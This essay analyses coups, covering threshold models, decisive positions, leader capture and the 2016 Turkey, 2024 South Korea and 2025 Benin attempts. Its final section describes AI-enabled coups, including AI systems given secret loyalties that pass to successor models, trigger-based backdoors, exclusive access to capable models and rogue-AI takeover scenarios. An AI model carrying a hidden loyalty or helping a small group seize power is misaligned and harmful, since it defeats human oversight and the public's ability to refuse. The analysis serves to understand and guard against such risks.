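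To connect the attempt condition, which is a minimum probability of winning, with the success threshold, which is a share of officers, suppose the colonel can't sound out his colleagues without giving himself away. He thinks the government's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The other officers have as much to lose as to gain, so the coup will win if the strength is 0.5 or less. The colonel therefore has a 50 percent chance of winning, and he waits because he needs 60 percent.

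Suppose he wins over the commander of the palace guard, which makes the government weaker by 0.1. Its strength now lies between 0.1 and 0.7, his chance rises to 67 percent, and he tries. He might instead promise better posts to everyone who joins, so that they have twice as much to gain as to lose. If they believe him, the success threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and his chance rises to 78 percent. A small gain in control or in rewards can lead a plotter to try when he otherwise wouldn't have, and outside observers would see little change beforehand.

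### Why about half of attempts succeed

Waiting also lets the colonel try later, when the odds may be better. This is why, in Capozza's model, the success rate of coups reflects how much risk plotters will accept more than how strong governments are.

If every plotter waits for an even chance of winning and acts as soon as he has one, about half of all attempts will succeed. If governments then become much harder to overthrow, plotters will have to wait longer for an even chance, and many will never get one. Attempts will become rare, but about half will still succeed. Someone who looked only at the success rate would wrongly conclude that governments were no safer. The historical record roughly fits this pattern. Baker and colleagues found that coups have become modestly less frequent in recent decades, while their success rate has stayed fairly steady.

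This selection may also explain why they found so little that predicts success. A rich democracy may be far stronger than a poor dictatorship, but the few people who attempt a coup against it will be those who have found an unusual opening. The two kinds of country could then look equally vulnerable when we compare only the coups that were attempted. A model that ignores this selection would underestimate how much government strength differs between countries.

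If Capozza is right, we can also infer something about the plotters from the usual success rate. Someone who requires an even chance must think success would improve his present position by as much as failure would worsen it. This seems reckless for a person with a secure career who might hang. Perhaps many plotters weren't secure, like the colonel who was about to be put on trial. Or they may have been overconfident, requiring a 70 percent chance and believing they had it when the true chance was 50 percent. We can't tell which explanation is right from the success rate. The rate may also be higher than the chance plotters require, because a sudden crisis can raise a plotter's chances from 30 percent to 80 percent overnight, well past the point at which he would have acted.

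Capozza also changes the outcome for officers who stay out. In the basic game they get nothing whichever side wins, but in reality the winners often purge people who didn't support them. Suppose an officer who stays out of a successful coup loses c. Joining then saves him c as well as gaining him b, so the threshold becomes (b + c)/(b + c + k). When k = 9b and nobody punishes bystanders, only governments with a strength of 0.1 or less will fall. If officers expect the plotters to punish bystanders as harshly as the government punishes rebels, so that c is also 9b, the threshold rises to 0.53. A reputation for cruelty can therefore help a coup, but according to Capozza only up to a point, because officers will not want to join a junta that might purge them next.

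Capozza concludes that selective government terror protects a regime, while indiscriminate terror helps to bring it down. If the government punishes only plotters, it deters them by making failure more dangerous. If it arrests officers at random, loyal officers are no longer safe either, so they have less to gain by waiting.

### How surviving one coup can deter the next

In Little (2017), *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, they all know that it is fairly strong. They may then never rebel again, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal.

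The global game shows why this can happen. The reasoning that led officers to join began with governments so weak that they would fall on their own. Once a government has survived an attempt, everyone knows it isn't that weak, so no officer has a reason to join without expecting others to. The reasoning then has no starting point, and "nobody joins" becomes a stable outcome even if the rewards for joining rise sharply. Little's model also has stable outcomes with later attempts, if officers come to expect one another to take part.

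New regimes are more vulnerable to coups because nobody has tested them. In the data that Baker and colleagues used, regimes that fell to a coup were 5.7 years old on average, while those that survived an attempt were 11.5 years old. This fits Little's account but doesn't prove it, because some countries have fragile politics for other reasons and so never have an old regime.

For regimes that survive this early period, Little's model doesn't clearly predict whether conditions that seem to invite a coup will lead to one. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by students at the London School of Economics, covers 150 countries over four decades. It finds that recent changes in a country, such as a sudden political or economic decline, predict coups better than its usual conditions alone. The study doesn't test whether surviving one attempt deters the next. A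 better test would compare governments that had just defeated a coup with similar governments that had never faced one.

### What the formulas leave out

In the basic model, some officers overestimate the government's strength and others underestimate it, but nobody tries to mislead them. Real plotters exaggerate their support, and a successful lie can change the outcome. Suppose b = k and the government's strength is 0.55, so it should survive. If the plotters convince everyone that its strength is 0.45, all the officers join, and the coup succeeds because it needed only 55 percent of them. In principle, lies could bring down any government with a strength of 1 or less, and a government could save itself by exaggerating its strength. Officers know that both sides have reason to lie, so they will discount what they hear, but it is hard to say by how much. Some later models address this, including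 one by the economist Chris Edmond on information manipulation, which Capozza cites.

In the model, officers also choose all at once. In a real coup, those who decide later can see what has already happened. A commander who would have refused to start a coup may join one if the presidential guard has already surrendered. Plotters can use this by approaching the most willing units first, so that more cautious officers see a movement already under way. But if the first unit to move is publicly arrested, officers who were ready to follow will not join, and the coup will fail quickly even though most of the army would have joined it.

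The model's most serious omission is that it treats all officers as equals. Each is a tiny part of the total, so no one officer's choice can decide the outcome. Capozza instead gives each participant a weight that depends on their weapons, the people who take their orders and how near they are to the seat of power. Extra numbers alone add nothing, so even a large crowd does not amount to a small coup. Two thousand soldiers around the presidential palace may carry more weight than thirty thousand on a distant border, and doubling the force on the border would make no difference.

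Capozza assumes this in his model rather than measuring it, and the assumption may be too strong. The high success rate of popular coups suggests that large numbers of people sometimes help, if only because soldiers are reluctant to fire on a crowd. But some people surely have more influence than others, so the share A in the formula has to be a share of influence. A plotter with a tenth of the army's soldiers could hold most of that influence or almost none of it.

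## Which positions decide the outcome of a coup

A person's influence over a coup depends mainly on the position they hold. Luttwak explains this by comparing the modern state to a machine. The state employs so many people that it can only work if each of them carries out orders that come from the usual superior in the usual form. A tax clerk or a sergeant doesn't investigate who is behind an order before obeying it. A small group that takes over the right offices can therefore use the rest of the state without first winning over everyone who works for it.

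Luttwak defines a coup as the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which plotters then use to take control of the rest from the government. They use soldiers and officials whom the state has already recruited, armed and paid, so they don't need to raise an army as rebels do.

This only works if the state behaves like a machine. Luttwak thinks officials in the most advanced countries judge whether an order is proper before they carry it out, so plotters gain much less by taking over senior offices. In a few very small states, officials are so close to the ruler that plotters can't separate them from him. The most vulnerable states lie in between, with large bureaucracies that obey without much question.

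### How few units matter

Portugal had about 150,000 people in its armed forces in 1967. About 100,000 soldiers were in its African territories, and the air force could bring home only about a thousand a day. Many of the troops in Portugal were barely trained or had no transport. Luttwak concluded that three or four battalions, perhaps 4,000 people, or less than 3 percent of the armed forces, could have intervened effectively in Lisbon in the 12 to 24 hours that plotters need to take over the government.

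Plotters could have ignored the rest, because the coup would already have succeeded or failed by the time troops arrived from Africa. If it had succeeded, a new government would have been there to give the troops orders.

Plotters need to recruit some of the units that can arrive in time and have the others stay where they are for a day. They don't have to defeat them. But having few relevant units also makes a coup fragile, because plotters have few places to find recruits and, Luttwak warns, a single loyal formation may be enough to defeat the attempt if everyone else is neutral.

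Rulers know which units can decide a coup. When Israel attacked Syria during the war of June 1967, Salah Jadid, the head of Syria's junta, kept his two best brigades in their barracks. He had used them to take power the year before. When his war minister begged him to send them to the front, Jadid replied that they might save a few square miles of territory but that the regime could fall without them.

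People without weapons sometimes hold the decisive position. In Russia in 1917, General Kornilov needed trains to bring his soldiers to Petrograd, then the capital, and the railway workers' union refused to run them. According to Luttwak, this did much to defeat him. The railways were a chokepoint, meaning a position, office or system that many others depend on, which gives whoever holds it influence out of proportion to its size. They mattered only because Kornilov's troops were outside Petrograd, and a general with as many soldiers already in the city could have ignored the union.

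### The leader

A president who is still free can order troops to resist, ask other governments for help, and tell the country that the coup has failed. Plotters who detain him prevent all of this and may also force him to resign in public, as soldiers in Mali did with President Keïta in 2020.

Matthews collected data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. He counted a leader as captured if plotters detained him at any point, even if he later escaped or they killed him in custody, but not if troops surrounded him without ever detaining him. Matthews estimates that an otherwise typical coup had an 84 percent chance of success if the plotters captured the leader and a 25 percent chance if they did not. These estimates account for several other factors, including whether a general led the coup and whether the country was a democracy.

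Capturing the leader probably doesn't explain all of this very large difference. Soldiers sometimes arrest a president because they have already won. If his army abandons him at noon and the plotters arrest him at two o'clock, Matthews's data record a captured leader and a successful coup, although the army's decision came first. Well-organised plotters are also more likely both to find the president and to win over other units. Leader capture is therefore a good sign that a coup will succeed, but it is harder to say how often it causes the success.

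Even if the estimates are right, about one coup in six fails after the plotters capture the leader. In August 1991, the Soviet coup committee held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, but the coup still failed. In April 2002, Venezuelan officers detained President Hugo Chávez and installed a businessman in his place, but soldiers loyal to Chávez retook the palace and he was back in office about two days later.

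### Presidential guards and nearby troops

A presidential guard is a small, well-armed force that protects the leader and takes its orders from outside the regular army. Matthews estimates that plotters captured the leader in 56 percent of coups without such a guard and 28 percent of coups with one. When generals led the coup, the figures were 69 and 39 percent. Matthews found a similar result using a model that accounted for the possibility that plotters avoid leaders with strong guards.

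Combining these estimates with the ones for success gives a coup about a 58 percent chance of succeeding without a guard (0.56 × 84 percent plus 0.44 × 25 percent) and about a 42 percent chance with one (0.28 × 84 percent plus 0.72 × 25 percent). This calculation is rough because the estimates come from different sets of coups and it assumes that guards affect the outcome only by protecting the leader. It suggests that one small unit in the right place can substantially lower the chance that a coup succeeds, though the government would still be at risk.

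One of Matthews's cases shows why the location of a force can matter more than its size. President Mujib of Bangladesh distrusted his army, so he built up a separate militia of 30,000 people, who were paid better than the soldiers. But he had no presidential guard. In August 1975, two army battalions under junior officers entered the capital before dawn. The militia was many times larger than the attacking force, but some of the attackers surrounded its bases so that it couldn't help, while others broke into Mujib's house and killed him.

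In Saigon in November 1960, rebel officers seized the broadcasting stations, occupied the army's headquarters and closed the airport. But the palace guard kept them out, and President Diem used the time to call in two divisions from outside the city. When those divisions arrived, the rebels surrendered. Diem needed the divisions as well as the guard, which could hold the palace for a while but could not retake the capital.

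A guard's commander is also well placed to stage a coup. In Niger in July 2023, the head of the presidential guard detained the president he was supposed to protect, and the army's leaders soon accepted the result. Matthews leaves coups by guards out of the estimates for leader capture, so the estimates measure how useful a loyal guard is but not how often guards are loyal. The guard stayed loyal to Niger's new rulers when soldiers attacked the palace in August 2026. It pushed the soldiers back, as Ehigiator (2026) reported in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, and then retook an air base with Russian help.

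Plotters can control the centre of a capital and still lose, as the Japanese rebels of February 1936 did. Troops in the capital give plotters time, but the plotters need to use it to win over the rest of the army or at least keep it away.

### Command and communications

Most soldiers move only when someone they are used to obeying tells them to, so a plotter who controls the army's command can send units loyal to the government away from the capital or order them to stay in barracks.

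High-ranking officers don't always have the power to move troops. Luttwak describes armies in which battalions take their orders directly from general headquarters, while divisional commanders have grand titles but no real part in the chain of command. If one of these commanders ordered a battalion to move, its officers would probably question the order or report it.

Albrecht and colleagues' data also suggest that an officer's place in the regime matters. Of the coups they attribute to political outsiders, 49 had a general among the plotters, while 40 of those they attribute to insiders had none. The insiders' much higher success rate may therefore reflect what they controlled and whom they knew as well as their rank, but it doesn't show which of these mattered most.

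South Korea in 1979 is an example of a powerful office under a fairly junior general. Until 1977, the army, navy and air force each had their own security organisation. The United States pressed South Korea to merge the three so that it could respond better to North Korean commandos. Two years after the merger, when President Park Chung Hee had been assassinated, the two-star general in charge of the merged command, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to arrest the army's chief of staff. He later made himself president. Luttwak thinks this could not have happened if three organisations had still been competing.

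Communications matter because they carry these orders. If plotters cut communications, the president may be unable to reach loyal troops. Plotters also want broadcasting stations to convince other officers that the coup has succeeded. Both kinds of communication are harder to cut than they were in 1960, since a president can reach commanders and the public with a mobile phone. But more orders now pass through computer systems, and whoever controls those systems may be able to block or issue orders without occupying a building.

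Holding headquarters is not always enough for a coup to succeed. The rebels in Saigon held the army's headquarters but could not stop two divisions from marching against them. Plotters who occupy a command centre can send orders from it, but the officers who receive those orders still decide whether to obey.

### Parliaments, courts and heads of state

After a coup, the new rulers need ministries to pay salaries, courts to accept their decrees and other countries to deal with them. They get this cooperation much more easily if a parliament, a court or a head of state has approved the change of government, because officials can then obey without deciding for themselves whether the change was lawful.

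France in 1958 shows how much this approval can matter. The army in Algeria seemed close to open revolt, and the government in Paris was near collapse. President René Coty asked Charles de Gaulle to form a government, and de Gaulle received the power to rule by decree for six months and to write a new constitution. Luttwak considers this similar to a coup, although everyone formally followed the rules. Civil servants did not have to choose between two governments, because the old one had handed over its authority.

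In the 2002 coup in Venezuela, the plotters' new president dissolved the legislature and the supreme court by decree on his first day. Some of the officers who had helped to remove Chávez then withdrew their support. They might have done so anyway, since crowds were already demanding Chávez's return, but the decree made it much harder for any officer to claim that he was defending the constitution.

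Luttwak argues that plotters could carry out a coup in Britain but would probably not stay in power for long. Many people there are politically active, and even those who disliked the old government would have good reasons to defend the principle that governments must come to power lawfully. Plotters in such a country could seize power and still fall short of the holding threshold.

Elsewhere, legal bodies may matter very little. Soldiers in many countries have suspended the constitution, closed parliament and governed for years. A parliament that always does what the ruler wants can neither give plotters much legitimacy nor organise resistance. Matthews counted captured leaders but not captured parliaments, so the evidence on how much a parliament matters comes mostly from individual cases.

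Foreign governments can also affect whether a new regime looks lawful. American law bars direct aid to a government whose elected predecessor fell to a military coup. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that invoking this law too early may turn an unstable coup attempt into a completed one. Undecided officers could take the announcement as a sign that the plotters have won.

### Turkey, South Korea and Benin

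The three attempts below failed within a day, although the people behind them held very different positions.

| | Positions held | Positions missed | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, July 2016 | Chief of the general staff, state broadcaster, an air base | President, parliament, most of the army's commanders | About nine hours |
| South Korea, December 2024 | Presidency, defence ministry, martial law command | Parliament, full obedience of troops | About six hours |
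| Benin, December 2025 | State television, a military camp | President, Republican Guard, other barracks | The same day |

On the night of 15 July 2016, coup plotters in Turkey detained the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, and several other senior commanders. They also used a nearby air base to fly jets over Ankara. Turkey's General Staff later put their number at 8,651, or 1.5 percent of the armed forces.

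Detaining Akar prevented him from giving orders, but he refused to support the coup, so his capture did not make other officers obey the plotters. The commander of the First Army in Istanbul, Ümit Dündar, publicly opposed them. Legislators from several parties met in the parliament building that night while the plotters' aircraft bombed it. Soldiers sent to capture President Erdoğan at his holiday hotel arrived after he had left. He landed in Istanbul before dawn, and the soldiers blocking a bridge over the Bosphorus surrendered in the morning.

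Erdoğan escaped and rallied his supporters, and Matthews's estimates suggest that capturing him would have helped the plotters a lot. But they would still have had to deal with the First Army and the crowds, so we can't conclude that the coup failed just because he escaped. If Erdoğan had been under arrest, Dündar and other commanders might have given in, or they might have fought to free him.

**South Korea.** President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup on 3 December 2024, declaring martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. The army's chief of staff, as martial law commander, banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police and soldiers went to the Assembly, and special forces broke windows to get inside.

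Yoon already held the highest office in the state and lawful command of its armed forces, so he did not have to capture a leader, a headquarters or a broadcaster. But he did not control the Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members, 151 of 300, demand it. Some members climbed over fences to get into the building. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and the soldiers began to leave soon afterwards. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

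The soldiers could probably have prevented the vote by force. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The orders came from the right people through the right channels, but many of those who received them did as little as they could. Luttwak expects this kind of discretion in an advanced state.

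The vote mattered too, because it gave the troops a lawful reason to go home while Yoon was still insisting on martial law. It would have been less effective if the soldiers had not already been reluctant, and they might have become more willing to enforce martial law without it. In other countries, the legislature may have less legal power, or the troops may be more willing to obey the president.

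**Benin.** On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. International IDEA's *Benin* (2025) reports that other soldiers had attacked Talon's residence and the homes of senior officers. The plotters had thus targeted the leader, the military command and the national broadcaster, but they held only the broadcaster. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bénin : un an après, retour sur la tentative de coup d’État* (2026) reports that their message played on a loop for a few minutes before the channel's signal was cut. The interior minister then announced on television that the coup had failed.

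The Republican Guard fought off the attackers at Talon's residence. In SaharaReporters' *President Talon Reveals How Benin Republic Foiled December 7 Coup* (2025), Talon said that officers at all the other barracks had called the general staff or the guard's commander to ask for orders, and that detachments from two nearby towns had come to help. If so, the broadcast persuaded almost none of the officers the plotters needed. Those officers could still reach their usual commanders, who remained loyal. Talon had good reason to exaggerate the army's loyalty, but no sizeable unit seems to have joined Tigri after the announcement.

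Benin's government also had foreign help. Talon asked Nigeria for support, and the Nigerian air force helped drive the plotters from the television station and a military camp, as Premium Times reported in *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* (2025). France provided intelligence. Soldiers from four West African countries were to follow, according to DW's *Benin* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations lists the coup as "reversed" rather than failed, although the plotters never captured Talon. His freedom mattered because he could ask a neighbouring president to send aircraft. Without the aircraft, the plotters might have held out longer, but they had already failed to take the residence.

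### Which positions are necessary

None of the physical targets that plotters usually go after is strictly necessary. Matthews estimates that a quarter of coups succeed without the leader's capture. Generals have taken power by announcing that they had done so, with few troops on the streets. Seizing airports, bridges and railways helps mainly when it delays forces that would otherwise arrive in time to stop the coup. Seizing state television is useful if the broadcasts convince other officers, which they failed to do in Benin.

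A coup seems to succeed only if no force that can reach the capital in time is both willing to fight for the government and strong enough to win. Plotters may achieve this by commanding those forces, persuading them, blocking their way or acting before they can organise. They also need enough officials to carry out their orders after the fighting ends. Where officials and soldiers care about legality, winning their cooperation may require a parliament, a court or a head of state to consent, or at least to stay silent.

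This explains why no fixed share of troops is enough for a coup to succeed. A coup in Bangladesh succeeded with two battalions, while one in Turkey failed with more than 8,000 people. Yoon had lawful command of all of South Korea's armed forces and also failed. Percentages of an army are misleading because they include soldiers who can't arrive in time or won't obey.

The number of positions that plotters need depends on how many centres of power could carry on without the capital, so a fixed share of territory is not a good measure either. In a centralised state, control of a few square miles of the capital may be enough, since everyone else takes orders from there. In Nigeria in January 1966, power was divided between the federal capital and the regions, especially the north. The young officers who staged the coup killed both the federal prime minister and the northern ruler, but Luttwak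 thinks they had spread themselves too thinly, and the army's most senior officer took power instead. In Lebanon, he argues, plotters who seized the government in Beirut would gain only parts of the city, because each of the country's religious communities would take control of its own region.

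## How AI could replace the people a coup depends on

Past coups depended on people who could refuse. Plotters needed soldiers to drive the tanks, other commanders to stay in their barracks, and officials to come to work the next morning. President Yoon's self-coup in South Korea failed partly because the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly did as little as they could. If machines that carried out every order had guarded the doors, lawmakers would probably not have got inside to vote down martial law.

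AI could remove a coup's need for human cooperation. Whoever controls an automated unit's orders can use it from the start, whereas soldiers may hold back to protect their careers or to see which side is winning.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a small group could seize power using AI systems that obey a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, or exclusive access to very capable systems. Each takes away a different group's chance to refuse, and plotters could combine all three.

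### AI systems that obey one leader

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson and his co-authors argue that this spreads power through a society, because any of these groups can refuse to work. If AI systems did the work and took orders from one person, that person would have much less reason to keep anyone else satisfied. They think this would be most dangerous in the armed forces. A head of state might push for military AI systems that put his orders above the law, and competition with a rival country might lead the army to adopt them before anyone had built proper safeguards.

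AI systems that replaced soldiers would remove the risk that soldiers refuse orders. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 lost confidence in their troops, but they would not have had that worry about armed robots under their control.

A rich democracy would also lose some of the protection against coups that Luttwak saw in the independence of civil servants if it replaced many of them with AI systems that follow orders without question.

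Automated staff would also help a new ruler keep power. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a government can't run a country without its people, and Davidson and his co-authors think AI workers could make both ineffective. The ruler could even replace the supporters who put him in office and might otherwise overthrow him.

Automation helps a plotter only if he can decide whom the systems obey. If the makers of a military AI system trained it to refuse unlawful orders, it might be less obedient to a ruler than the soldiers it replaced. A leader already in office is well placed to decide whom the systems obey, because he can give security or efficiency as his reason.

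### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system would do its official job well until it had a chance to advance that person's or group's interests. Davidson and his co-authors think that the leaders of AI projects could create such systems most easily, especially once AI does most of the projects' research. The head of a company could tell the AI systems that build its next model to make it secretly loyal to him. The new model would do the same to its successor, and so on, until armies and ministries were using systems that served him.

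A plotter with secretly loyal AI systems doesn't have to recruit people who might refuse. Human plotters have to approach officers one at a time, and any officer may say no and report the plot. If each of 50 recruits has a 2 percent chance of informing, and they decide independently, the plot has only about a 36 percent chance of staying secret. Adding copies of one AI model doesn't increase the risk in this way, because they all have the same disposition, but anyone who discovered the loyalty in one copy would expose it in all of them. Secrecy also keeps customers from refusing, since no army would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed the supplier's chief executive.

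Davidson and his co-authors point to experiments in which researchers trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and then to do something harmful. These show that a model can hide a disposition from its users. But a secretly loyal system would also have to recognise what served its master in situations nobody had foreseen, and hide its loyalty from testers for years.

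### Exclusive access to capable systems

A plotter who wants a new weapon, a way into the army's computers or a legal pretext for closing parliament normally needs engineers, hackers or lawyers. Any of them could refuse, or go to a journalist. A plotter with AI systems that could do this work would not need their help.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest that company executives or government officials might keep the most capable AI systems to themselves on security grounds. Once AI systems could improve themselves, the leading project might also move far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders could then develop autonomous weapons without a human workforce, or hack into the state's existing automated forces. The people trying to stop them would have only weaker systems.

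In one recent case, exclusive access did not last long. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. About a month later, Schneier (2026) noted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, to be comparable. A lead of a few weeks is much longer than a coup takes, but it leaves little time to design and build weapons. The danger would be greater if leads became longer or if a company kept a model secret.

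### How an automated share changes the threshold

The formula for the success threshold can illustrate how much automation might matter, though it doesn't describe any real army. Suppose AI systems hold a share m of the influence over a coup's outcome and human officers hold the rest. As before, θ is the share that must join for the government to fall, b is what an officer gains by joining a coup that succeeds, and k is what he loses by joining one that fails. Without automation, a coup succeeds when θ is at most b/(b + k).

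If the automated share obeys the plotters, they start with m. An officer whose estimate of θ falls exactly on the cutoff still has no idea how many of his human colleagues will join. For him, the plotters' total could equally be anything from m to 1, so the chance that it reaches θ is (1 − θ)/(1 − m). He is undecided when this equals k/(b + k), which gives

θ* = m + (1 − m)b/(b + k)

If the automated share obeys the government, the plotters' total can only be between 0 and 1 − m. The same reasoning gives

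θ* = (1 − m)b/(b + k)

| Automated share (m) | Officers have equal amounts to gain and lose: machines obey plotters / government | Officers have nine times as much to lose: machines obey plotters / government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.04 |

When m is 0.3 and officers have as much to gain as to lose, plotters who control the machines can topple a government with a strength of up to 0.65. If the government controls the machines, the limit is 0.35. The two limits differ by m, whatever the officers stand to gain or lose, so more automation makes a government safer or less safe depending on who controls the machines.

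Automation matters most where fear of punishment has kept a government safe. When officers have nine times as much to lose as to gain, a government without automated forces falls only if 10 percent of the army is enough to topple it. If plotters control a 30 percent automated share, that limit rises to 37 percent, because the threat of punishment doesn't deter machines. If the automated share they control is at least as large as the share of the army needed to topple the government, the plotters don't need any officers.

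The colonel from the earlier example waited because he had a 50 percent chance of winning and needed 60 percent. If he controlled an automated share of 0.3, his chance would rise to 75 percent and he would attempt the coup, but it would fall to 25 percent if the government controlled that share.

These formulas assume that officers know whom the machines obey, which they wouldn't if the loyalty were secret. Suppose that θ is 0.5, b equals k, and an automated share of 0.3 secretly obeys the plotters. Officers who think it obeys the government will join only if θ is 0.35 or less, so none of them joins, and the machines alone are not enough. But if every officer sees the machines change sides, the limit rises to 0.65 and the officers join. Plotters could even win by falsely convincing the officers that the machines were on their side, because the officers would then join and their 0.7 share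 would be enough without the machines. The outcome therefore still depends on what officers expect, unless the automated share is large enough to win alone.

The illustration also leaves out fighting. It counts only who joins the plotters, so a drone that attacks them counts the same as one that stays in its hangar. In reality, automated forces that fought for the government would strengthen it and raise θ.

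### How much of an army AI could command today

For the United States, m is probably close to zero today. Steckler (2026) argues this in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, drawing on his experience as a company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is physically guarded, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet.

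Even drones largely depend on people who could refuse to help with a coup. According to Steckler, the drones that the military calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, and they use narrow AI built for particular tasks instead of the general-purpose models that AI companies sell. Somebody has to switch on a small drone before it can fly, and crews load the larger attack drones onto catapults. The automated share in the formula should therefore include only forces that can act without any of these people, which are far fewer than the drones with some AI on board.

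Steckler also expects the military to change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horses obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. He accepts that AI could overcome any single obstacle to seizing military power, but thinks it is very unlikely to overcome them all.

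That last argument depends on how closely the obstacles are linked. If a takeover needed five independent things to go wrong and each had an even chance, all five would happen about 3 percent of the time. But a war with a major rival could lead an army to buy autonomous weapons, put them under central command and cut short their testing within a few months. The chance of everything going wrong together would then be much higher than the product of the separate chances.

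An army that changes slowly in peacetime can also change quickly in war. The United States Army had no armoured divisions at the start of 1940 and sixteen by the end of 1943, while some of its cavalry were still on horseback. Its slowness to give up horses is therefore weaker evidence that it would automate slowly than it first appears, although the growth in armoured divisions doesn't show that it could automate as quickly, since tanks needed crews and the Army had millions of recruits to train.

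The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. If the command takes charge of operating drones, more of what the military automates will be under one chain of command, though the new headquarters won't itself make drones less dependent on their crews.

The strongest reply to Steckler is that a coup doesn't require control of the whole military. Luttwak calculated that less than 3 percent of Portugal's armed forces could have intervened effectively in Lisbon during a coup. If an army had 1,000 units and only 30 could reach the capital in time, automating ten of those 30 would automate 1 percent of the army but a third of the units able to intervene. An army could change as slowly as Steckler expects and still reach that point early, particularly if a president wanted an automated guard.

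Steckler is also writing mainly about AI systems that seize power for themselves. Locked armouries and isolated computers are serious obstacles for a rogue AI system, but a president or defence minister can order access to both. Soldiers have stopped such leaders by refusing to obey, and the leaders would have a lawful way to replace soldiers with machines.

Steckler considers a route that needs few weapons, in which AI persuades or threatens leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Coups have usually succeeded in a similar way, but he points out that the forces would still have to obey. Turkey's plotters held the chief of the general staff in 2016, and most of the army still ignored them. His argument is therefore convincing for the present, when almost every weapon needs a willing crew, but weaker for a future in which a small force near the capital could operate its weapons without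 one.

### What happened when armies bought more tanks

Armies have replaced soldiers with machines before, and this doesn't seem to have made coups more common. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops with coup attempts worldwide between 1979 and 2019. The data covered 6,153 country-years, 155 of which had at least one attempt.

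Countries with more mechanised armies had fewer coup attempts, even though plotters can use tanks to reach the palace quickly and intimidate anyone who resists. The estimated yearly risk of an attempt was 3.5 percent at the bottom of the study's mechanisation scale, 1.8 percent at a level higher than in about three-quarters of the cases, and about 0.6 percent at the top. These estimates account for income, population, military spending, regime type and recent conflict.

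Choulis and colleagues think armour deters plotters by making failure worse. If two tank brigades end up on opposite sides, they can kill many of each other's soldiers and wreck much of the capital. Armoured units are also hard to use for a surprise attack. They are usually based outside the capital and are easy to notice on the move, and crowds can block them in narrow streets, as happened in Turkey in 2016. Senior officers also know how many vehicles each unit has, so they are harder to fool with exaggerated claims of strength.

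This raises k in the threshold formula. If officers start with as much to gain as to lose and the possible loss then doubles, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

Another explanation is that governments that fear their generals may avoid giving them tanks, while those that feel safe buy whatever the army needs. Mechanised armies would then attempt fewer coups even if the tanks deterred nobody. An older theory is that new equipment keeps officers content, but the link between mechanisation and fewer coups remains after controlling for military spending, which is some evidence against that theory.

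Even if Choulis and colleagues are right, their result may not carry over to automation. In their account, plotters hesitate largely because soldiers might kill one another, and tanks have crews. If drones did the fighting, a clash between two units might destroy equipment without killing anyone in either unit. Officers would then have less to fear from a failed attempt, and halving k would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. Small drones also don't need a road into the city. Other parts of the explanation might still apply, since a drone battle over a capital could kill many civilians, and officers would probably know roughly how many drones each side had.

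### Watching subordinates

Rulers can also use AI to monitor the people they still employ. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) argues that AI lets dictators monitor unreliable subordinates more closely or replace them. A general who can win a war can also stage a coup, so dictators have often preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates, and their states have worked badly as a result. A ruler who could detect disloyalty early, or do without subordinates, could have a capable state without the risk that capable subordinates pose.

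Software can monitor officials, but it may not last if its use depends on their cooperation. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). The system seems to have worked, but local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

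A system that looks for plotters also has difficulty because plotters are so rare. Someone has to decide how suspicious an officer must look before the system raises an alert. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

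Suppose that 20 of an army's 10,000 officers are plotting. A system that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will produce about 218 suspects, of whom 200 are loyal. A system that requires stronger evidence might flag only ten loyal officers but miss ten plotters, who could be enough for a coup. If the ruler arrests all 218 suspects, he may give loyal officers a reason to rebel, as in Capozza's model, where indiscriminate terror helps bring down a regime.

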